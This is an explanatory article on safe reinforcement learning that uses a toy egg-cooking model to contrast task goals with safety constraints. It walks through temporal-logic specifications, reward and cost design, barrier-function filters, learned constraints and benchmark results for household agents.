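# Combining a task goal with safety constraints in reinforcement learning: cooking an egg without burning it

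## Why cooking an egg is harder than leaving it alone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or a robot controlled by one) learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds constraints on how the agent may earn that reward. For example, a warehouse robot should fetch a parcel without hitting anyone. In many such tasks, the agent can avoid doing harm by keeping its distance from whatever it might damage. This doesn't work when the agent's job is to change something and changing it too much is the harm. An agent cooking an egg has to heat it, since doing nothing would leave it raw, but must stop before the egg burns.

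The agent has a *task goal*, the change it has to bring about, and a *safety constraint*, a condition it must never break or may break only up to a stated limit. Here the goal is to turn a raw egg into a cooked one, and the constraint is that the egg does not burn. The difficulty is in meeting both, since either is easy alone. The agent could avoid burning the egg by leaving the stove off, or make sure it doesn't stay raw by turning the heat up full and walking away. *SPOC* (2026), a test of planning for household robots, also requires both in its scoring. An agent that has to put a cooked slice of bread on a plate succeeds only if it completes every sub-goal and breaks no safety constraint while doing so.

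### The egg as a decision problem

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, a formal model in which the next situation depends only on the current one and the agent's action. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard loop, in which the agent receives the state at each time step, picks an action according to its policy and collects a reward. A small version of the egg task can illustrate each term with numbers that a reader can check by hand.

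The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. Here it is a single number from 0 to 4 for how done the egg is. The egg is raw at 0, 1 and 2, cooked at 3 and burnt at 4. A real robot needs far more than one number. In the robot-arm tasks of *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), the state is a list of 53 numbers that record present and previous positions and the goal's position.

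An *action* is a move the agent can make. It can apply high heat for one step, which raises doneness by 1 with probability 0.9 and by 2 with probability 0.1. It can apply low heat, which raises doneness by 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. It can also lift the egg out of the pan, which carries no penalty and ends the *episode*, or one complete attempt at the task.

The agent can also do nothing, which has no effect before the first heating step, while the pan is cold. Once the pan is hot, an egg left in it keeps cooking as if on high heat. To keep the heat low, the agent therefore has to act at every step, like a cook holding the pan a little above the flame.

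A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. "High heat until the egg is cooked, then lift" is a policy, and so is "lift at once".

The *reward* is the number of points the agent receives, and the agent tries to maximize the total over the episode. Serving a cooked egg earns 10 points, while a raw or burnt egg earns 0. Each step of heating subtracts 1 point, which stands for time and fuel. The egg model doesn't discount later rewards, though many formulations do, making a point now worth more than a point later.

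Writing down a reward for a real egg would be much harder. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives scrambling an egg as an example of a task with no obvious reward function, since the function has to work from the robot's sensors. TechRadar's article on the work, *Teaching machines not to cheat is the latest project of Google DeepMind*, listed some of what the function would have to cover: even cooking, seasoning, no bits of shell, and "not burnt".

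Harm is measured by a separate number, the *cost*. In the egg model, the cost of an episode is 1 if the egg burns and 0 if it does not. The *safe rl* page in the documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library, describes the usual arrangement, in which every action returns both a reward and a cost, and the agent maximises reward while keeping cost under a threshold. The separate cost matters because reward alone does not distinguish a burnt egg from a raw one, since both earn nothing apart from the penalty for the steps the agent took.

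### Two ways to cook it

The hasty policy uses high heat until the egg reaches level 3, then lifts it. The egg can burn only from level 2, where a jump of two levels skips "cooked" and lands on "burnt". It passes through level 2 with probability 0.91, either by two single steps (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or by one double step from the start (0.1). From there it burns with probability 0.1, so the policy burns 0.91 × 0.1 = 9.1% of eggs. But the policy is quick, averaging 2.81 steps, because the agent always heats once at level 0, heats at level 1 in 90% of episodes and heats at level 2 in 91% of them.

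A more careful policy uses high heat at levels 0 and 1 and switches to low heat at level 2. High heat is safe at level 1 because even a double step only takes the egg to level 3. Low heat never adds more than one level, so this policy never burns an egg. But each step of low heat raises the level only a quarter of the time, so getting from level 2 to level 3 takes four steps on average, and the whole episode takes an average of 1 + 0.9 + (0.91 × 4) = 5.54 steps.

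| Policy | Served cooked | Burnt | Average heating steps | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift at once | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| High heat until cooked | 90.9% | 9.1% | 2.81 | 6.28 |
| High heat at 0 and 1, low heat at 2 | 100% | 0% | 5.54 | 4.46 |
| Low heat throughout | 100% | 0% | 12 | −2 |

The hasty policy earns more reward than any other, so an agent that learns this task perfectly from reward alone will burn about one egg in eleven. The designer penalized time but not burning, and the extra steps of low heat lose more reward than the occasional ruined egg. If the penalty for a heating step were less than a third of a point, the careful policy would earn more than the hasty one and the conflict would disappear. So whether reward and safety conflict depends on numbers that a designer may have picked without thinking about burning.

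The bottom row shows the opposite mistake, which is to use low heat throughout. This is as safe as the careful policy, but so slow that the agent would do better to serve the egg raw. The careful policy earns more because it slows down only at the one level where high heat can do damage, so the agent has to know which level that is.

### Nothing bad, and something good

Computer scientists faced the same two demands in the 1970s when trying to prove programs correct. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished two types of property that need different kinds of proof. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something must happen. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) recalled that Robert Floyd had already shown how to prove that a single program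 gives a right answer if it stops, and how to prove that it does stop. Lamport needed broader versions of both ideas because few programs made of several processes running at once are supposed to stop.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) supplied the exact definition of liveness, alongside a formal definition of safety. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies it.

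"The egg never burns" is a safety property, because once the egg reaches level 4, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "The egg is eventually cooked" is a liveness property, because an egg that has stayed raw for a thousand steps may still be cooked on the next one. The definition of liveness covers every possible sequence of states, including those in which a burnt egg becomes a cooked one again. A real egg can't recover from burning, so burning it both violates the safety constraint and makes the task goal permanently unreachable.

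Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A designer can therefore always split a requirement into something to avoid and something to achieve, with nothing left over. One of their examples has nearly the shape of the egg task: an event of one kind eventually happens, and only events of another kind come before it. (Temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens when, has a single symbol for this.)

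The technical meaning of "safety" is wider than the everyday one. For example, serving requests in the order they arrive is a safety property, even though violating it may harm no one. Avoidance alone is too weak a requirement because, as Hillel Wayne observes in the newsletter *Computer Things*, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property but never does anything good. In the egg model, "Lift at once" is such a system. Liveness alone is also too weak, because it sets no deadline for the good outcome and doesn't restrict what else happens before it.

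Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, applies this division to agents that act in the physical world. He separates invariant goals, which an agent must respect at every moment, from transient goals, which it can set aside once it has reached them. A self-driving car heads for its destination (transient) while never colliding with anything (invariant). An agent needs transient goals to make progress and invariant goals to prevent harm, so he concludes that it has to pursue them jointly. That seems right, but it leaves open how hard the joint pursuit is, which varies a great deal between tasks.

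### The vase and the omelette

The best-known example in the safety literature comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, they imagine a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. They suggest that the designer should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment."

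Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, pairs the vase example with one about a robot making an omelette. She defines a *side effect* as a disruption of the agent's environment that is unnecessary for achieving its objective. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot could easily have gone around it in a little extra time. Breaking eggs is not a side effect when the robot's task is to make an omelette, since the task requires it. Her paper with Orseau and others uses the same two examples and points out that in both, the agent, left to itself, takes an action it cannot undo. A rule against irreversible actions would therefore protect the vase but also forbid the omelette, however valuable the omelette was.

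Burning falls under Krakovna's definition too, since a cooked egg does not require a burnt one. Yet it behaves quite unlike the broken vase.

The robot with the box can stay further from the vase and still reach its goal, because its progress and the danger to the vase are separate quantities. In the egg model, a single number, doneness, measures both progress and danger. The cooked state is next to the burnt state, so every step towards cooking the egg also brings it closer to burning. The agent can only choose how fast to approach the cooked state and when to stop.

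Common test tasks look more like the vase. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) includes experiments in OpenAI's Safety Gym environments, where an agent earns a point for each goal position it reaches while avoiding randomly scattered hazardous areas. One harder version also scatters vases that the agent has to avoid. The robot-arm study from 2026 has the arm close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug on the same table. The arm can leave more room around the mug and still close the drawer all the way.

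Examples in which the agent could damage the object it is handling still don't capture much of the difficulty of cooking an egg. DeepMind (2017) gave the example of a robot that has to put a vase of flowers on a table without breaking the vase or spilling the water. In *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021), a simulated robot hand has to turn an egg to a target position. Because eggs crush easily, the researchers added contact force readings to the state. This task is closer to cooking, but turning the egg further does not crush it. The goal depends on position and the harm depends on force, so a gentler grip can reduce the danger without leaving the egg short of its target.

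Cooking an egg also can't be undone, and neither can burning it. A car that overshoots a parking space can reverse and try again, but an agent that overshoots level 3 has lost that egg. The task reward does discourage burning somewhat, because an agent that burns the egg misses out on the 10 points it would have earned, whereas the box-moving robot loses nothing by breaking the vase. As the table shows, this deterrent is too weak to change the best policy.

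Standing still is always safe for the robot near the vase, but for the cooking agent it is safe only until the pan is hot. High heat adds at least one level per step, so an egg at level 3 is certain to burn if it stays in the hot pan for one more step, and an egg at level 2 burns within two. Stopping to wait for a human when in doubt, which is sensible for many robots, would therefore burn the egg once the pan is hot.

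Other researchers have described this problem in other settings. Amodei and colleagues note that if a robot is carrying a heavy box, suddenly ceasing to act may be far from passive. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that toy environments usually have a well-defined action for doing nothing, but the real world does not. Even in a toy version of the egg task, two things could count as doing nothing. The agent could never light the stove, which leaves the egg raw, or it could stop acting halfway through cooking, which burns the egg.

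Wayne's observation about the system that just sits there holds only when nothing changes unless the system acts. On a hot stove, the egg keeps cooking, so an idle agent can break a safety constraint. *SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark for household agents built on language models, treats missed time windows as a separate kind of hazard, with "turn off the stove within 2 steps" as its example. "Turn off the stove eventually" is a liveness property, which no finite delay can violate. Adding the two-step limit makes it a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because there is a definite moment at which the agent has failed.

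Turning off the stove may be called a *safety goal*, something the agent must bring about for safety. *SafetyALFRED* (2026), another household benchmark, includes such goals in its task definition. Whenever the current state meets the definition of a hazard, the agent must choose the corrective action until the hazard is gone, and it must still finish its original chore.

In the egg model, lifting the egg is both the corrective action and the last step of the chore. Lifting it at level 2 prevents the burn but serves a raw egg. Lifting it at level 3 prevents the burn and completes the chore, but one step later the egg is burned and the chore has failed.

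## Writing down what must change and what must not

The egg model so far has one goal and one harm. A robot in a real kitchen could also set fire to a paper towel or leave the stove on afterward, and the model would count neither as a harm. To cover such cases, a designer can write four statements: the change the agent should make to an object, the harm it must not do to that object, the harms it must not do to the surroundings, and the state it must leave things in.

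Such statements are easy to misread when written in ordinary language. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a single sequence of events, makes them exact enough for a program to check.

| Statement | In words | In LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Change wanted | The egg is eventually cooked | F cooked |
| Harm to the egg | The egg is never burnt | G ¬burnt |
| Harm to the surroundings | While the stove is on, there is no paper near it | G (stove on → ¬paper near stove) |
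| State left behind | If the stove is on, it is later off | G (stove on → F stove off) |

F means "eventually", so the statement after it has to be true now or at some later step. G means "always", so the statement after it has to be true at every step. The sign ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then". Two other common LTL operators are X, which means "at the next step", and U, which means "until". For example, "¬lifted U cooked" requires the agent to leave the egg in the pan until it is cooked, and the egg must eventually get cooked. F and G are shorthand, since "F cooked" means "true U cooked" and "G ¬burnt" means "¬F burnt".

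The goal "F cooked" alone allows the agent to burn the egg, because an egg that burns at level 4 was first cooked at level 3. Adding "G ¬burnt" rules this out. To satisfy both formulas, the agent must take the egg out at level 3, although neither formula specifies that action.

The rules about paper and the stove follow examples in *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a framework for checking household agents against rules written in temporal logic. *SENTINEL* also gives a version of the stove rule with a deadline, which requires an oven to be off within ten minutes of being turned on. Its tests leave out deadlines because current household simulators don't keep time accurately enough.

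### During the task and at the end

The rules against burning the egg and against paper near the stove apply at every moment, whereas the stove has to be off only when the agent finishes. Requiring the stove to be off at all times would make cooking impossible, and checking for paper only at the end would let the agent cook with a paper towel against the burner and remove it afterwards. A final inspection would still reveal a burnt egg, but detecting harms that leave no trace requires monitoring the whole run. IS-Bench, a benchmark of household tasks, therefore checks whether agents take precautions in the right order.

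If the reward depends only on cooking the egg, the agent has no incentive to turn the stove off afterwards. The egg model has this flaw because lifting the egg ends the episode, so nothing that happens later affects the score. Extending the episode is not enough to fix this. Suppose the agent can turn the stove off after lifting the egg, but loses 1 point for the time this takes. The careful policy then earns 4.46 points if the agent leaves the stove on and 3.46 if it turns the stove off, so an agent trained to maximize reward will leave it on.

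The designer could instead give the 10 points only if the egg is cooked *and* the stove is off. This works when the cooking succeeds. But once the egg has burnt, the agent can no longer earn the 10 points, and it scores one point more by leaving the stove on. The hasty policy would leave it on in the 9.1% of episodes in which the egg burns. It would average 5.37 points, still more than the careful policy's 3.46. The stove rule therefore has to be separate from the goal and apply whether or not the egg turns out well.

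*Real-World Cooking Robot System from Recipes Based on Food State Recognition* (Kanazawa, Kawaharazuka and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-armed robot at the University of Tokyo that fried an egg in butter from a written recipe. A language model turned the recipe into a list of cooking functions, and a planning program filled in the steps that recipes leave out, such as picking up the bowl. The recipe's last step was to cook the egg until it was done, so nothing in it would lead the planner to turn off the stove. The researchers added an end condition to every recipe, requiring the robot's hands to be empty and the stove and water to be off. They also added a condition that applied during the task, which let the robot move to another part of the kitchen only if the stove and tap were off.

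### From a formula to a reward

A designer can use a formula to check whether a finished run was acceptable, but an agent that is still learning needs feedback on whether it is getting closer. Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019), in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, derived both a reward and a safety filter from one specification. They tested the method at Boston University on two robots making hot dogs. One robot grilled the sausage, put it in a bun and added ketchup, and the other served the hot dog when a customer appeared.

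Their version of temporal logic applies to runs of finite length, so "eventually" means "before the episode ends". Each formula also has a numerical value, its *robustness*, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. In the egg model, a designer could count an egg as cooked if its doneness is between 2.5 and 3.5. The robustness of "cooked" is then the smaller of (doneness − 2.5) and (3.5 − doneness). This is −2.5 at level 0, rises to −0.5 at level 2 and 0.5 at level 3, and falls back to −0.5 at level 4. An agent that receives this number as its reward gets feedback at every step. Without the upper limit, a burnt egg would score 1.5, three times as much as a cooked one.

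For "eventually" (F), the robustness is the highest value during the run, and for "always" (G) it is the lowest. A run in which the egg passes through level 3 and then burns scores 0.5 on "F cooked" and −0.5 on "G ¬burnt". Joining two formulas with "and" takes the lower of their values, so the run scores −0.5 and fails.

Li and colleagues used software to convert the hot-dog specification into an *automaton*, a diagram of states joined by arrows, each labelled with the condition for following it. The current state shows how much of the task the robot has completed. The reward at each step is the robustness of the condition for moving to the next stage, so when the robot has to pick up a sausage, its reward rises as its gripper gets closer. If several arrows lead onwards, the reward is the robustness of the condition nearest to being true.

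Other arrows lead to *trap states*, from which the robot can no longer complete the task without a violation. The conditions on those arrows became the safety constraints, which a filter called a control barrier function enforced. The filter takes the action that the learning algorithm proposes and adds the smallest correction that keeps the robot safe. It relies on a margin *h*, which is positive when the robot is safe, and requires that

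h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state)

where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The margin can shrink by at most a fraction α in one step, so it never drops below zero.

A filter on the egg model that blocked every action with some chance of reaching level 4 would turn the hasty policy into the careful one. But the filter would have to predict what each stove setting does to the egg. The hot-dog filter was simpler because it only had to predict the movement of a gripper, for which the researchers assumed a simple linear formula.

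The safety margins stayed above zero throughout training in simulation. When the researchers switched the filter off and penalized violations instead, the robots gradually learned to avoid unsafe areas but still entered them during training. The filter also helped the robots finish the task, partly because an attempt without it ended at the first violation, which gave the robot less practice. Over 30 trials per policy, each robot succeeded most often with the filter, the automaton's reward and a "knowledge base" of general facts, such as that a gripper can't be open and closed at once. Success meant completing the task while remaining safe, according to Sheeley's *Robot Reinforcement*, the university's own account. Policies trained to imitate 200 human demonstrations never managed the cooking task.

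The specification included turning off the grill as an explicit step after applying the ketchup. This has a similar weakness to giving the egg's 10 points only if the stove is off, since a robot that gets stuck on the ketchup never reaches the step that turns off the grill. Li and colleagues found that the ketchup step succeeded less often than the others. A separate rule that the grill must be off at the end, whatever else happens, would have been safer.

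The specification also leaves out the hardest part of cooking, since it has no condition for "cooked", only a five-minute wait. The safety constraints that the paper describes keep the arms inside their working area and clear of the grill, but they don't stop the sausage from burning.

### When is an egg cooked?

Cooking by the clock works if every egg heats at the same rate. In the egg model, the best timer for high heat is three steps. It cooks the 72.9% of eggs that rise by one level at each step (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and burns the other 27.1%. Under the hasty policy, the agent also uses only high heat, but it checks the egg before each step and burns only 9.1%. Checking the egg therefore prevents two thirds of the burning, even before the agent learns to be careful.

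Real robots have often relied on timers too. *Continuous Object State Recognition for Cooking Robots Using Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that earlier robots cooked pancakes and omelettes by heating time, without observing the state of the food directly. It also notes that food changes continuously and in ways that are hard to program by hand. Egg white, for example, sets gradually, with no exact moment when it becomes solid.

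The change can be described in words. In *Recognition of Heat-Induced Food State Changes by Time-Series Use of Vision-Language Model* (2023), a robot uses a vision-language model, which is trained on images together with text, to compare each camera image with two descriptions, one affirming the change and one denying it. The model gives the probability that the affirming description is correct. The robot smooths this probability over time and acts when it crosses a threshold.

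Kanazawa and colleagues used examples instead of descriptions. A person watches a recording of an egg frying and marks the moment it is cooked. Every image before that moment gets the label 0 and every image after it gets 1, and a simple classifier learns to tell them apart. When the robot cooks, the first image the classifier labels 1 counts as the moment of change.

The timing errors were large for a food that burns. In a preliminary test, a classifier given a view of only the pan's contents was 19.5 seconds late in recognizing that an egg was cooked, and the egg took 115 seconds to cook. A classifier given a view of the whole pan was 66 seconds early. With new recordings, the classifier was 6.7 seconds early, whether it was trained on one recording or three. Each figure comes from a single test recording, so together they give only a rough idea of the method's accuracy.

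When the robot fried a real egg, the recognition step made little difference, because the pan was already hot when the egg went in and the classifier judged the egg cooked as soon as the robot had put down the bowl. The egg was fine, and the researchers ate it. However, the robot had no way to recognize a burnt egg, so it could check "F cooked", with some error, but not "G ¬burnt". Kanazawa and colleagues left detecting burnt food to future work and suggested using smell and temperature.

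Gupta, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had far more data for *Real-Time Cooked Food Image Synthesis and Visual Cooking Progress Monitoring*. The Samsung team recorded 1,708 sessions of 30 foods in an oven fitted with a camera, and chefs marked three stages of doneness in them. Models that classified doneness directly or predicted the remaining time did poorly on new food, because thickness, moisture, seasoning and the oven itself all vary. So the researchers built a system that takes a photo of the raw food and generates pictures of how it would look at each stage. The user picks one, and the oven stops when the food looks most like it. Evaluators judged that the system stopped at the right doneness about 90% of the time.

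This is a good result for an oven, but it is weaker evidence about preventing burning. All three stages that the chefs marked were edible, so the system has no examples labelled as burnt. It also stops when similarity to the chosen picture peaks, which it can detect only after similarity has started to fall and the food is slightly past the target. Overshooting slightly hardly matters for a cheesecake, but it would in the egg model, where the level after "cooked" is "burnt".

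The user's choice of picture also shows that "cooked" is partly a matter of taste. *Improving Robotic Cooking using Batch Bayesian Optimization*, by Junge, Hughes and George Thuruthel, describes a University of Cambridge robot that used people's ratings to improve its omelettes. According to *This Robot Learns How to Cook Your Ideal Omelet*, an article on the project, the robot could vary the salt, the pepper, the whisking time, the mixing time in the pan and the time on the heat. Tasters rated each omelette for flavour, appearance and texture.

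The robot used Bayesian optimization, which estimates statistically how the settings affect the ratings and uses that estimate to choose better settings. It suits tasks that allow few trials, and here the tasters could eat only a limited number of omelettes. The usual version tries one setting at a time and gets a score for it before choosing the next. But as the University of Cambridge's *A good egg* explains, people are better at comparing tastes than at giving them absolute scores. The researchers therefore changed the algorithm to work in batches, so that tasters could compare several omelettes.

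The university reported "quantifiable improvements" from the method but gave no figures. Fumiya Iida, who led the research, said the omelettes generally tasted great and were much better than expected. The university's account mentions no separate limit on burning, so a scorched omelette would presumably just have got a low rating. Relying on ratings is reasonable when the worst outcome is a bad omelette. But if the person giving the ratings likes well-browned eggs, the goal moves closer to burning, and a designer who wants to keep the two apart has to define "burnt" without relying on that person's taste.

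### Harm that depends on what came before

Doneness is hard to observe partly because it depends on all the heat the egg has received. In the egg model, the current doneness level summarizes this history. A robot that observed only the stove's setting couldn't tell warming a raw egg from burning a cooked one, because the setting would be "high heat" in both cases.

A constraint is *non-Markovian* if the current state and action are not enough to determine whether the agent has broken it. The designer can add the missing quantity to the state, as the egg model does with doneness. If the designer doesn't know what is missing, a summary of the history can be learned from examples instead. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, did this using *trajectories*, the sequences of states and actions that make up an attempt. Each trajectory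 had a single label, safe or unsafe, which didn't identify the step at fault.

They trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a summary of the steps so far. For each step, it estimates the probability that the step is safe given the previous ones. The product of these probabilities is the probability that the whole trajectory is safe. Ten steps with a probability of 0.99 each give a product of about 0.90. If one of them drops to 0.01, the product falls below 0.01 and the network classifies the trajectory as unsafe. Training on whole trajectories therefore teaches the network to identify which steps make a trajectory unsafe.

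The agent then learns to maximize its reward while keeping the predicted share of safe trajectories above a target (90% in the main experiments). The agent receives the network's running summary along with the current state, so it can be more careful after a risky stretch. In one simulated task, a vehicle had to drive in circles without spending more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. In another, a walking robot had to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps under a limit.

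Low and Kumar's agents learned to stay within these limits, while agents trained on reward alone collected more reward but broke them. Agents that didn't receive the summary did worse on several tasks, including the walking robot and the circling car. They did almost as well on the others, probably because the current state often contains some information about the past.

The method needs many labelled examples of harm. Low and Kumar collected about 400,000 trajectories per task from an agent learning without any constraint, and the trained network classified 97% to 99% of them correctly. Even if every trajectory in a set that size came from the hasty policy, about 36,000 eggs would burn. The labels also came from a script that already contained the rule, so the experiments show that a network can recover a rule that someone could have written down. It is harder to say whether the network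 would do as well with labels from people who disagree about what counts as burnt.

### Checking an agent against the rules

SENTINEL instead starts from written rules and tests whether agents built on language models can follow them. Zhan and colleagues sort the rules into *state invariants*, which forbid a situation at all times, and *ordering constraints*, which require one thing to follow another. In the egg specification, the rules about burning and paper are state invariants, and the stove rule is an ordering constraint.

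The researchers check each agent at three levels. At the semantic level, the agent translates a safety rule from English into LTL, and a program tests whether its formula is logically equivalent to the correct one. At the plan level, the agent writes a list of subgoals, and the program checks the list against the rules before the agent acts. At the trajectory level, the agent acts in a simulated home. Since the same agent may act differently each time, the researchers run every task five times, merge the runs into a tree and check that no branch breaks a rule. This check uses computation tree logic, which adds "on every path" and "on some path" to the operators of LTL.

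A 2026 revision of the paper includes newer models. The table gives the percentage of correct translations, then the percentages of plans and of runs that reached the goal without breaking any rule.

| Model | Rules translated correctly | Plans successful and safe | Runs successful and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 86.9% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.7% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 11.1% |
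| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 76.3% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 15.0% |

DeepSeek V3.1 was the best of these at translating rules and at planning, but only 15% of its runs were both successful and safe. Zhan and colleagues attribute much of the drop to details that a plan doesn't contain, such as the exact coordinates an agent chooses, and to the low-level controllers that carry out the movements, which have no safety checks. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the plans were for 91 tasks in one simulator, while the runs covered 211 scenes in another with more detailed physics.

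Models translated some kinds of rule much less accurately than others. GPT-5, an earlier model, translated 99.3% of ordering constraints correctly but only 36.7% of state invariants. Invariants with a condition attached, such as the rule that there must be no paper near the stove *while it is on*, were harder to translate than flat bans. Models also sometimes wrote the right formula for an ordering constraint but then produced a plan that didn't follow it.

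Gemma-3-27B, which worked from camera images, was safe mainly because it got little done. It broke no rule in 77.3% of its runs, more than any other agent in the trajectory test, including GPT-5.5. But it reached the goal in only 30.5% of its runs, and just 15.6% were both successful and safe.

### Harms nobody wrote down

This checking depends on someone having written the right rules. The four statements in the egg example don't stop the agent from scraping the coating off the pan or using up the last of the butter. Low and Kumar argue more generally that designers are known to be bad at specifying rewards, and that there is no reason to expect them to be better at specifying safety costs. They add that most other methods for safe reinforcement learning, including those based on temporal logic, assume detailed knowledge of what safety requires.

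SENTINEL's rules confirm this. People wrote them by hand, and the scenes cover 75 of the 115 kinds of object in the simulator. Zhan and colleagues don't claim the list is complete. Their checks also can't prove that an agent is safe, because a harmful branch may not have come up in the five runs.

Part of the objection can be answered, because a rule doesn't have to name every object it covers. SENTINEL's rules refer to properties such as "dangerous appliance" or "liquid", and a database records which objects have them. If someone adds a new kind of grill and marks it as a dangerous appliance, the existing rule about turning off such appliances covers it. Formal rules can also expose a mistake before training starts. Li and colleagues first checked the task against their knowledge base, so that a designer would find out at once if it was impossible.

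A language model can judge safety without a list, but it did worse than the formal checker in the one direct comparison. Zhan and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 up to three rounds of feedback on its runs, either from the checker or from the same model acting as a judge. The checker's feedback raised the share of runs that were successful and safe by 14.6 percentage points, and the judge's by 8.5. The comparison somewhat favours the checker, because the formal rules also decided which runs counted as unsafe, and a judge that noticed some other harm would have got no credit for it. Even so, the judge missed or misidentified the problem in nearly 83% of the unsafe runs, and these were hazards that somebody had already thought of.

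The same objection applies to learning the rules from examples. A network trained on labelled trajectories can learn a pattern that the designer couldn't put into words, but someone still has to recognize which trajectories are bad. If the labellers ignore what happens to the butter, the network won't learn to protect it.

The objection is much stronger against some of the four statements than others. A designer can completely list the change wanted and the harms to the egg because both concern one object, though doneness is hard to measure. Describing how the kitchen should be left takes a longer list, but a designer can write most of it by going through what the agent can switch on, open or pick up. The list of possible harms to the surroundings is open-ended, so the designer needs written rules for the dangers known in advance and a method that discourages unnecessary changes without having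 to list them.

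## Penalties for harm and limits on harm

After writing down the goal and the safety constraint, designers must still decide how much speed the agent should give up for safety. They usually either subtract points for each harm or set a limit on harm and let an algorithm work out how many points to subtract, though both methods can produce an agent that never cooks.

### The price of a burnt egg

Suppose the stove has only a high setting. The agent can follow the hasty policy, which heats the egg until it is cooked, or lift the egg at once and serve it raw. The hasty policy earns 6.28 points on average and burns 9.1% of eggs. If each burnt egg costs P extra points, its average falls to

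6.28 − 0.091 × P

Serving the egg raw earns 0, so the hasty policy scores higher until the penalty P reaches 6.28 / 0.091, or about 69. A policy that starts cooking and gives up partway loses reward for the heating and usually serves a raw egg, so it is never the best choice. Below 69, the agent burns 9.1% of its eggs, and above 69 it leaves every egg raw. A designer who would accept 5% can't get that rate by setting a fixed penalty. At the threshold, the two policies tie, and every mixture of them scores the same.

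At level 2, even a low penalty P can change the agent's choice. One step of high heat loses 1 point and cooks the egg nine times in ten, so it is worth −1 + (0.9 × 10) = 8 points before the penalty for burning and 8 − 0.1P after it. Low heat takes four steps on average and always cooks the egg, so it is worth 10 − 4 = 6 points. The two are equal at P = 20. Above that, the agent chooses low heat and does not burn the egg.

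| Penalty per burnt egg | High heat only | High and low heat |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Burns 9.1% | Burns 9.1% |
| Between 20 and 69 | Burns 9.1% | Cooks every egg, burns none |
| Above 69 | Leaves every egg raw | Cooks every egg, burns none |

With a penalty of 100, the agent therefore cooks the egg perfectly if it has a gentle way to cook and leaves it raw if it doesn't. An agent with a low setting might also leave the egg raw if the penalty puts it off cooking before it learns what the setting is for.

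The thresholds also move when something unrelated to burning changes. If each heating step subtracts 1.5 points instead of 1, high heat at level 2 is worth 7.5 − 0.1P and low heat is worth 4, so low heat becomes the better choice only when P exceeds 35. A penalty of 25, which used to prevent all burning, would now prevent none.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object to fixed penalties in general because a designer cannot check before training which penalty will give the safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The egg's thresholds are easy to calculate only because the model gives the exact effect of each heat setting, which nobody knows for a real stove.

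OpenAI's announcement *Safety Gym* (2019) uses the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable even though the designer meant the fine to prevent it. OpenAI proposes instead that the designer choose an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm raise the fine until the car meets it.

### Limiting how often it burns

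A *constrained Markov decision process* puts this alternative into mathematical form. It adds a cost and a limit to the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary decision process. If J_r is the expected total reward of a policy and J_c its expected total cost, the problem is to

maximise J_r subject to J_c ≤ d

where d is the limit. In the egg model, J_c is the share of eggs that burn.

On a stove with only high heat, an agent that cooks with probability q burns 0.091 × q of its eggs. A 5% limit on burnt eggs therefore allows q to be at most 0.05 / 0.091, or about 55%. The best policy is to start cooking 55% of the time and otherwise do nothing. Out of 100 eggs, the agent serves about 50 cooked, 5 burnt and 45 raw, and it earns 3.45 points on average. This satisfies the constraint exactly, but most people wouldn't call it safer cooking, because each egg the agent cooks is as likely to burn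 as before.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to combine reward and cost in one formula, the *Lagrangian*:

L = J_r − λ × (J_c − d)

The *Lagrange multiplier* λ sets how much each unit of cost reduces L. The agent chooses its policy to maximize L, while λ rises if the cost is over the limit and falls if it is under. They settle where the cost equals the limit. On the high-heat stove, this happens at λ = 69, which equals the penalty threshold because both are the reward the agent gives up for each burnt egg it avoids. The limit also gives the agent a reason to choose the mixture that burns 5% of eggs, which the penalty alone did not.

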